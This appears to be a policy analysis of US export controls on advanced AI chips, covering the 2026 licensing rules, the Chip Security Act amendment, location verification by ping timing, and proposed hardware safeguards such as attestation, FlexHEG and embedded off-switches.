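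An exporter can apply for a licence before the testing is done if it commits to supplying the certificate later. Without either the certificate or that commitment, the presumption of refusal applies. The rule does not specify what happens after a failed test. It does not explicitly require the laboratory to report the failure to the Bureau, or the exporter to disclose it if a second laboratory passes the same batch. It might therefore be legal for an exporter to look for a laboratory whose test is easier to pass, though lying about the figures would be illegal.

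### Does anyone test the chip's security?

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that the test covers "performance and security." The rule's preamble refers instead to technical capabilities and functions.

The regulation's operative text makes this a test of performance, and a press release can't add to what it requires. The laboratory must be able to confirm four figures, all of which measure speed or capacity. The applicant, not the laboratory, supplies the "Security demonstration", which is about the buyer's premises. Paragraph (dd) doesn't require anyone to check whether the chip has a root of trust, rejects altered firmware or matches its approved design.

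The laboratory has to certify the "functions" that the application describes, so if the Heron's designer wrote that the chip runs only signed firmware, the laboratory would arguably have to confirm it. But the paragraph doesn't require an applicant to describe any such function, and an applicant has little reason to volunteer a claim that could delay its shipment. The Bureau could require a real integrity check by adding such functions to the list of required specifications.

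Under the current rules, a Heron with a backdoor could receive an accurate certificate. So could one whose firmware lets its new owner raise the clock speed after delivery, because the laboratory confirms the figures before export but does not have to check whether they can change.

This is still an important precedent, because a binding American regulation already makes the export of an AI chip depend on an outsider's certificate about that chip. The regulation has rules on the outsider's nationality, finances and competence, and a penalty for going without the certificate. But it has no security requirement for the outsider to test the chip against.

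### What has happened so far

Sales under the rule began slowly, partly because China also had to approve the imports. In February, Ma (2026) reported in *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China* that Washington had approved small amounts but Nvidia had earned nothing from them. By May the Bureau had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026), but Beijing had not yet given formal approval.

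The first chips had left by 14 July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that a limited number of chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

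In a filing, Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 July, with less than 1 percent from shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that share amounts to fewer than 30,000 chips. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

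If the exporters followed the rule, at least one laboratory has certified at least one batch of H200s. The laboratory's name, its test method, the number of chips it sampled and whether any failed do not appear to be public. The rule doesn't require publication, and American law generally keeps licensing information confidential. Nobody outside the process can therefore judge whether the test is rigorous or a formality.

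There is evidence of problems in the rest of the export process. Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The article doesn't show that anyone rushed the laboratories. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* covers an investigation that found two approved buyers with empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. Even an accurate laboratory certificate would not reveal these problems with a buyer.

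### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule of November 2026 (RIN 0694-AK50) is mainly about such rentals. The Bureau's stated aim, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

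The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main test. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

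The rule thus uses the formula for scoring one chip to measure a whole rental business. At 15,832 each, it takes 758 H200s to exceed the threshold. If the owner of the 4,000 Herons rented them all to a Chinese company, their combined score of 72,000,000 would be six times the threshold. Splitting them between buildings wouldn't necessarily keep the total under the threshold, because the rule adds up the scores of data centres that are networked to work as one.

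The rule also applies if the use changes later. An operator that bought its Herons for European customers would need a licence before transferring them within the country for a use above the threshold, even if it was not involved in the original export. Data centres that were already providing that much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Someone has to track who is using which chips. A chip that reported its own use could in principle supply the evidence, but the Bureau chose to rely on the companies. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule as requiring data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns them. For a cloud company, this mostly means checking contracts, billing records and corporate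 registers.

The other changes Morrison Foerster lists also concern places and companies. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American buyers. Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that the advanced chips they handle belong in the upper tier of 3A090. Under the 2025 version, one way was for an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. That test concerned the chip itself, but a transistor count, like TPP, is a performance limit and not a safeguard. None of the changes in the firm's summary requires a chip to contain a protective function or pass a security test.

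### Trusted data centres

The United States has also tried approving data centres in advance. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its "validated end user" programme to data centres in specified countries. The programme lets exporters ship to pre-approved customers under a general authorisation, without a separate licence for each shipment. For data centres, the authorisation covered AI chips and almost everything else on the Commerce Control List that they need, provided that the recipient was what the Bureau called a trusted end user.

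Site security was central to this scheme. *Export license exception expanded*, a trade-law notice from the time, describes the purpose as ensuring high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at data centres that house advanced AI systems. An operator could meet such standards whichever chips it had installed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security updated the authorisation in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of that scheme. The 2024 authorisation came from a separate rule, so the repeal alone doesn't end the authorisation.

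For a lawmaker interested in hardware, pre-approval has one advantage over the January test. A laboratory in the United States examines a sample of Herons once, before export, whereas an approved operator has a continuing relationship with the Bureau and could lose a valuable status. The Bureau could require approved operators to buy chips with a certified root of trust, much as it already requires them to secure their buildings.

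## What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would require the US Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips come with a reliable way of showing whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The method doesn't have to be built into the chip. In the version that Huizenga offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, regular in-person counts of the chips could be enough.

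The bill responds to chip smuggling. Export licences do little to stop it, because smugglers either don't apply for one or lie about the buyer. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' trade figures for the same years. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the gap doesn't prove that the servers held restricted chips.

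### How the text has changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025. Within 180 days of its passage, exporters would have had to sell only chips "outfitted" with mechanisms to verify their location. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these mechanisms could include export certificates, regular check-ins with a server and software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The word "outfitted" came close to requiring a safeguard in the product itself, but it would not have required new circuits because software would have qualified.

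In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation.

The committee passed a revised bill in March 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within one year, covered chips going abroad would have to be "secured by" a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". The change of verb matters because a guard and a locked room can secure a chip that has no special equipment. The revised bill also doubled the deadline, which Rehman attributes to industry pressure.

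Huizenga's June amendment kept the one-year deadline and the words "secured by", but the duty would apply "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in a report that the Secretary of Commerce must write first. The limit in the March wording was what engineers could practicably do, but it would now depend partly on what the Secretary chooses to recommend. If the Secretary recommended only annual inventories, the rule could probably require nothing more.

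The Senate Armed Services Committee then reported its version of the defence bill on 16 June, the House passed its own on 22 July, and negotiators released a combined text on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The combined text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is more than 4,000 pages long. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

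The final chip-tracking section could be stricter or weaker than the June amendment. Negotiators often rewrite the text they are given, and a former White House official told Reuters that they had softened the MATCH Act. The June text shows in detail how its sponsor meant the scheme to work, but it is not a reliable source for the wording of the final law.

On 9 December there was no final law to cite. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the House Rules Committee was due to consider the combined text that day, before final votes in both chambers. The president would still have to sign it. On the day negotiators released the text, the Justice Department unsealed charges against three people accused of diverting Nvidia technology to China. In a press release, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026),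 the committee's chairman cited the case in urging Congress to pass the export controls by the end of the year.

### Duties and deadlines in the June amendment

The amendment would first require the Secretary to study which mechanisms could reveal diversion, what they would cost and how to encourage the industry to adopt them. The Secretary would have to consult chip companies, security experts and academics. Rules would follow in two stages. The dates in this table assume that the president signs the text on 31 December 2026.

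| Time after enactment | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | The Secretary reports to Congress with recommended mechanisms |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | The Secretary publishes proposed regulations |
| 1 year | 31 December 2027 | The Secretary issues the final rule |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | End of 2028 to end of 2031 | The Secretary assesses whether the mechanisms need enhancing |
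| Up to 2 years after an assessment | End of 2033 at the latest | The Secretary may require enhanced mechanisms |

The one-year rule could require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Designing and manufacturing a new chip takes years, so the rule would have to work with existing chips, plus whatever software, firmware or inspections people can add.

The later assessments go further. They must cover methods of preventing tampering, the cost of each method, its effect on the chip's performance and the risk that it introduces new vulnerabilities. The Secretary must also estimate what it would cost a smuggler to defeat the methods on a large scale. A good security laboratory would try to produce a similar estimate, but the amendment gives the job to the Secretary and doesn't require an independent examiner to look at any particular chip. The Secretary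 can require enhancements but doesn't have to, even after completing all four assessments.

The rule would cover data-centre products under entries 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z of the Commerce Control List, as well as functionally equivalent products. Entry 5A002.z covers similarly powerful products that the list classifies by their encryption features. The rule would exempt central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. It would apply to the Heron, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 18,000.

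The requirements would apply only to chips that go abroad, however, because the amendment rules out applying any to chips in the United States. If an American company bought 500 Herons for a data centre in Ohio, nobody would have to track them. A thief could later ship them to China illegally, and they might never have had a tracking mechanism. A designer might install the same firmware on every Heron anyway to avoid making two versions, but the amendment would not require it.

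The Secretary could set different requirements for chips that go abroad, depending on the region and the company. An American cloud company might only have to file statements about its data centre in Germany, while an unknown reseller in a smuggling hub might have to install tracking firmware. The Secretary would also have to explain how the rules apply in countries whose privacy or data laws restrict what a company can report.

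The amendment is weaker than the 2025 bill on failed checks. The final rule "may" require companies to inform the Bureau of Industry and Security if a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. If the Secretary left that requirement out, a tracking system could detect a missing Heron and nobody would have to tell the government promptly. The Secretary could still demand information for the official record of chips and their users.

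The waiver would let the Secretary suspend a requirement only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of competing foreign chips outside the rule. The Secretary would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. A Secretary who disliked the scheme would hardly need this seemingly strict waiver, because weak recommendations in the first report would have much the same effect.

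Penalties would come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on exports of civilian technology. That law allows civil fines of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, and prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations. At $30,000 a chip, a sale of 4,000 Herons is worth $120 million, so the maximum civil fine could be $240 million.

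### Four ways to account for a chip

The amendment defines a chip security mechanism very broadly and then lists four kinds. The Secretary decides which to require.

On-site audits or inventories are the least technical. They take place "at the end-user's approved destination", meaning the data centre where the buyer agreed to keep the chips. The data centre doesn't have the designer's plans and source code or the equipment for imaging a chip's circuits, so an auditor couldn't perform a design audit or an integrity audit there. Auditors visit to check whether the chips are still in the building, so a careful auditor would notice sixty missing Herons but not 4,000 with exchanged cells.

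Even the count of chips could be wrong. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. An operator with two data centres might relabel the chips from one and show them again at the other. An auditor could prevent this by having each chip sign a message with its own secret key, which would prove its identity better than a label does. The amendment doesn't require this.

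Companies could also vouch for their own chips by periodically confirming that every chip is accounted for. This option would be open to American companies, their subsidiaries and other businesses that the Secretary considers reliable. American companies using it would also have to certify that they keep continuous, secure control over the chips, including repair and disposal. The option suits a large American cloud company with data centres abroad. The foreign company that bought the 4,000 Herons could use it only if the Secretary had judged it reliable.

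"Ping-based location verification", the most technical of the named options, times a chip's replies to a trusted server. Its definition specifies "secure software- or firmware-enabled mechanisms" and doesn't mention hardware. The Secretary may also accept any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip. This could include a hardware safeguard or a better kind of inventory.

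### The clauses on hardware

The amendment's operative part ends with rules of construction, which guide agencies and courts in reading a law. Under them, nothing in the amendment directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability. The examples are a kill switch, which lets someone disable the chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops the chip from working outside an approved area. The same clause covers anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Another rule applies to any location verification mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware".

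Under these clauses, Congress would not direct the Secretary to require new hardware, but that doesn't amount to forbidding it. A Secretary who wanted a hardware safeguard could cite the power to make chips "incorporate" enhanced mechanisms. The Secretary could also argue that the clause on physical changes covers only location verification, and so doesn't apply to a safeguard such as a tamper-evident package.

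Chip designers would reply that Congress had made its preference clear. They might have trouble getting a court to hear them, because the amendment carries over a provision of the 2018 Act that exempts export rules from most of the usual judicial review. Still, a Secretary who relied on this reading would be taking a considerable political risk to use an optional power, and the amendment itself contains no hardware requirement.

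### Finding a chip with a stopwatch

Ping-based verification depends on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't prepare the answer in advance.

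Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this is 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres. The chip is almost certainly closer than that, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If signing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 6, and the limit would be 600 kilometres. A cautious regulator would still use 1,000 kilometres, since a cheat might sign faster.

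Suppose the Herons should be in Kuala Lumpur, a little over 300 kilometres from the landmark in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan. Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there through fibre would take at least about 20 milliseconds. Even over a microwave link, which carries signals at close to the speed of light, a reply within 10 milliseconds could come from no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

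A chip's country is harder to confirm near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip that answers a Hanoi landmark in 3 milliseconds could be in either country. The regulator would need a faster reply, or replies to several landmarks that together limit the chip's possible locations to Vietnam.

A delayed reply can only make a chip look farther away, so a congested network might cause a false alarm, and an operator gains nothing by slowing down the reply. A missing reply is harder to interpret. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or in a data centre that the owner has deliberately disconnected from the internet. A chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse can't reply, and a smuggler might well divert it at that stage.

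The more serious weakness is that someone could copy the chip's key, because timing only shows the location of whatever device signed the reply. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key. A smuggler who did so could send the Heron to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the pings. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests, but the method would need much larger trials before a regulator could rely on it.

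The amendment's software option therefore still depends on hardware. A Heron with the forgotten test command could run flawless tracking firmware and still send location reports that can't be trusted, because an attacker could read its keys. The amendment requires "secure" mechanisms but doesn't specify a root of trust to protect the keys, or a test of how well it protects them.

### What CSET found

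The most thorough public assessment of chip tracking is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It judged each method by whether others can verify the result, how accurate and secure it is, and how easily it can be repeated. It rated timed pings and physical inspections as the most feasible. The report also rated pings as more robust than other electronic ways of locating a chip, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in.

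CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up suspicious results. Pings become cheaper relative to inspections as the number of chips grows, because one landmark can check thousands of chips while an inspector has to travel to each site. A companion cost-benefit analysis by CSET also favoured pings, with only a few inspections.

The report describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) was more optimistic. It estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which is less than the price of 34 Herons at $30,000 each. CSET's proposal would need more than software, including the inspectors and somebody to run the servers, which may explain some of the difference.

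CSET expects location verification to produce leads for investigators and to make smuggling more expensive. Its report adds that the method's shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. Both the modest claim and the warning seem right. Tracking that skilled smugglers can defeat is still worth having if most smugglers aren't skilled, but regulators who believe it can't fail may neglect other safeguards.

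Two of the recommendations would fill gaps in the June amendment. The amendment leaves the question of which companies must comply to later guidance, although a Heron may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company within months. CSET wants one body to keep track of where each chip should be and check that it is there, however many times it is sold on. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

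CSET also wants a third party certified by the Bureau to run the landmark and reporting servers, because a designer that ran them would be investigating its own customers. The third party would be independent, but it would monitor the chips' locations and have no reason to examine their circuits.

Under CSET's approach, each company would choose its own method during a test period, and the Bureau could then mandate whichever worked best. The June amendment could accommodate this, since it allows requirements to vary by company and provides for a second stage.

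### The dispute over tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act again in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview. Foster acknowledged that Nvidia never put that in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

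Technical evidence supports the cosponsor's memory of a private conversation, which is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia already has software that can indicate which country its newer chips are in. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration of the timing method on H100s, an older generation of chip. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a firmware update would be enough, because the chips already contain the hardware they need to communicate.

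Calling the requirement "infeasible" therefore looks wrong, at least for Nvidia. "Untested" is fairer, since a demonstration doesn't show that the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat. The June amendment would partly meet the industry's demand for a feasibility review by requiring the Secretary to complete a study before issuing rules. However, the trade groups had wanted the review before Congress legislated at all, and 210 days is a short time for such a study.

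According to Transformer, Nvidia regards fears about backdoors and fears about tracking as one problem, because either could drive foreign customers to other suppliers. Knowing that a ping reveals only a rough location may not reassure a buyer in Riyadh who suspects that American officials could later add something to the same firmware. Supporters can point to the clause on kill switches, but it only keeps Congress from ordering one, and a foreign customer might want a firmer promise.

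Security critics object that any code that answers outside messages gives attackers another way to attack the chip. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2: Building an Attack Surface* (2026) also objects that attaching the Act to the defence bill inhibits debate. The criticism of the process has some merit, because lawmakers had only days to read the 4,000-page text before the expected vote. The security risk depends on how the designer implements the check. A small program that only signs a random number adds little risk, while a general channel for remote commands would add a lot.

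The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and couldn't reveal which models the chip trains or what data it processes. The group adds that companies such as Nvidia already collect more intrusive data about their customers. It also says that companies would prove where their chips are, without the government tracking them directly, and presents on-site audits as an alternative for data centres that keep their chips off the internet.

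The privacy argument is persuasive about what the timing method needs, but a particular designer's firmware might do more than that. A firmware review could check this for each version. The June amendment would make the Secretary prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when developing enhanced mechanisms, but it wouldn't require anyone independent to read the code, so a foreign customer would have to take the designer's word for what the tracking firmware does.

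## What hardware safeguards could a law name, and why have lawmakers not named them?

Only two of the hardware safeguards that researchers have proposed, attestation and confidential computing, are available in AI chips today. Designs that would make a chip enforce rules, or stop working without regular permission, have not been built. That is a good reason not to require those designs yet, but it doesn't explain why no law requires attestation.

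### Twenty mechanisms, few of them in the chip

Ansari lists 20 mechanisms for governing AI through computing hardware. Seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates each one using a scale based on technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a bare idea) to 9 (a proven system). Six mechanisms have separate entries for an easy and a hard version, which brings the total to 26 entries.

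| Rating | Readiness level | Entries | What they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | 8 | Cloud billing records, recognising AI workloads, power monitoring, trade-data analysis, physical inspection, cloud access control, export controls, licensing based on companies' reports |
| Near-term | 4–6 | 7 | Recognising disguised AI workloads, customer identity checks, location tracking by software, chip registries, attestation with commercial products, limits on networking outside the chip, controls on chipmaking supplies |
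| Requires research and development | 2–3 | 8 | Counting operations on the chip, attestation of workloads, proof of training, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, attestation that resists hostile states, off-switches, remote disablement, licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | 1 | 3 | Joint control of training runs by several parties, networking limits in the chip, remote disablement (because of political objections) |

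None of the eight deployable entries needs a new function in the chip. A regulator can read a cloud company's bills or inspect its building regardless of which chips the company uses. Two of the near-term entries, location tracking and commercial attestation, use the chip, but they build on features some chips already have. Nearly all the entries that would need new circuits are in the bottom two rows.

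The ratings reflect only Ansari's reading of the published literature, and chip designers may be further along than they have disclosed. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The general pattern would probably hold if a few ratings were corrected, because the gap between reading a bill and redesigning a processor is so large.

### Attestation and confidential computing

A chip that can attest to its firmware and keep its data isolated could let a developer prove something to a regulator without handing over the model.

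The claims that interest regulators are harder to prove than a firmware version. Ansari's examples are that a particular safety test ran and gave a given result, that a forbidden dataset was not used in training, or that the total computation stayed below a threshold. Suppose a developer says it trained a model on 400 Herons with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Signed reports could show that every Heron ran approved firmware, but not how many operations the training used. To prove the total, someone would have to write a program that counts operations, have each chip attest that it ran this program, and show that no other chips contributed to the training.

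Some of the parts exist, such as the H100's counters for operations, memory accesses and power use. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. That is why the same technology appears in two rows of the table. Commercial attestation is close to ready, while attestation of a whole workload still needs research.

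Scale is another problem, since the largest training runs use thousands of chips. Ansari reports that confidential computing on AI chips doesn't yet support work spread across several of them. That claim comes from a 2025 report. According to the same report, Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this support, so the limit may not apply to newer chips.

A law would also have to specify which chip must do the confidential computing. Many servers offer it on their main processor, which is much slower than an AI chip at AI work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites tests in which AI chips ran DeepSeek's models about 12 times as fast as main processors on average. If a statute required only "a server with confidential computing", a developer could buy one, leave the feature unused and do all its training on unprotected Herons.

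Nvidia built these features mainly for cloud customers who share machines with strangers. A RAND study that Ansari quotes found that the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers with physical access have defeated commercial secure hardware, so a law that relied on attestation would need to state what kind of attacker the chip must withstand.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

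The most ambitious proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency. They want it to let rival states check each other's AI development when they can't agree on an inspector.

The design puts the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

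For a training run on many chips, the guarantee processors would exchange signed records and combine them into one statement, such as "training this model took fewer than 10^25 operations". The regulator would learn that the statement is true without learning the exact number or anything about the model's design. In the hypothetical example, this would settle the developer's claim about its 400 Herons.

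The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run that passed a limit. Whoever controlled the rules could change them through firmware updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. A state could also leave out enforcement and use the same hardware only to verify claims.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what chips have done, provided that nobody could open many enclosures unnoticed. Guaranteeing how chips will be used requires a stronger enclosure, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the seal. The enclosure would then have to disable the chip before the owner got past the guarantee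 processor.

No product contains a FlexHEG, and Ansari notes that nobody has manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Even a perfect FlexHEG couldn't detect what people do with a chip's output. If a model searches a program for security flaws, for example, the guarantee processor can't determine whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

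Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to build the safeguard. Putting the guarantee processor on the AI chip or its circuit board gives the best security but takes years and needs the manufacturer's help. Adding it to finished machines, perhaps by replacing the controller that connects a chip to the network, is quicker, but an attacker may be able to disconnect it more easily. A firmware version could run on existing chips if their designers signed it, though it could be no more secure than the hardware it runs on. Software on the server's main processor is the easiest version for outsiders to develop, but an owner could also replace it more easily than the others.

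They also guess how much extra cost would count as a significant burden on developers: 1 or 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy regulations and 20 percent with high-level political support. Five percent of the $120 million price of 4,000 Herons would be $6 million. These figures estimate what buyers would tolerate, and the real cost could be quite different.

### Permission built into thousands of blocks

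An off-switch is simpler in principle, because it doesn't need to determine what the chip is computing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and performs it only if the block has recent permission.

When the chip starts, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, who can approve the block's use by signing a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops and the chip's calculations go wrong.

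The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen one. A thief could keep it offline in a shielded room, where it would run until it used up its allowance. The blocks are hard to bypass because there are many of them, and the thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the operations they control.

Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may not be enough once designers add protection against physical attacks, but even three times as many would use only 1.5 percent of the chip's transistors.

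If every block needed two licences a day, the authoriser would have to sign 80 million a day for the 4,000 Herons, or about 926 a second. One server could probably manage that, but it would have to be extremely reliable, because a long failure would stop every Heron at once.

A running chip would prove that someone with the signing key had recently approved its use. It would give no information about the model or the chip's location, although an authoriser could ask about both before signing. No AI chip has blocks that require this approval, and adding them would mean changing the design of a future generation. Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already own, is a commercial precedent for the basic idea.

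A gentler alternative is to slow the chip down. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested ways of restricting a chip's access to its own memory, using simulations of an Nvidia A100, a chip two generations older than Blackwell. Cutting some resources to an eighth reduced performance on certain AI tasks by up to 80 percent, with very little added circuitry. The paper leaves open who would decide to slow a chip down and on what evidence.

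### What lawmakers' own texts suggest

Lawmakers have rarely explained in public why they leave hardware out of legislation. The best evidence is the wording of the Chip Security Act, though readers can only partly infer the drafters' reasons from what they chose.

One likely reason is that lawmakers prefer **technology-neutral law**. The March 2026 version, as Rehman quotes it, accepts any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The usual argument for neutrality is that named technologies become obsolete, and it is especially strong for hardware because nobody can patch a circuit. If cryptographers abandon a method built into a chip's circuits, the owner may have to replace the chip. A statute that named the method would still require it until the legislature changed the law.

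But a performance standard can be technology-neutral and still require hardware safeguards in practice. For example, a law could require that even an owner who controls all the software on a server can't make the chip sign a false report. The Heron could probably comply only with keys and checks in its circuits. The Act instead lets the Secretary of Commerce accept periodic inventories. Neutrality therefore explains why the Act doesn't name a root of trust, but not why its minimum requirement is so low.

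The drafting also suggests that lawmakers have not named some safeguards because **the designs are immature**. The first rule could use only techniques that were already feasible, and CSIS notes that an earlier draft put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting data from them, until after a feasibility study. Ansari similarly advises governments to fund research on unfinished mechanisms, because requiring them too early creates rules that nobody can enforce. This is convincing for FlexHEG and embedded off-switches, because exporters could not buy either one if a law required it in 2027.

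This explanation is much less convincing for attestation, which Nvidia already sells. The Act's sponsors also said when they introduced it in May 2025 that the technology to carry it out existed, according to Newsroom America, though they were talking about tracking.

The designs also may not mature if lawmakers wait, because a chip company has little reason to develop a guarantee processor that no customer wants. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments create demand by asking for tamper protection and attestation in the chips they buy for high-security uses, or by adding them to security standards for data centres. They acknowledge that there is often no suitable standard to cite. Government purchasing looks like the better place to start, because a badly written requirement would harm a few contracts rather than a whole export market.

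### The fear of backdoors

The June 2026 amendment's clause on kill switches suggests that lawmakers and chip companies share this worry. By then, China had shown how a foreign government might react to even the suggestion of control.

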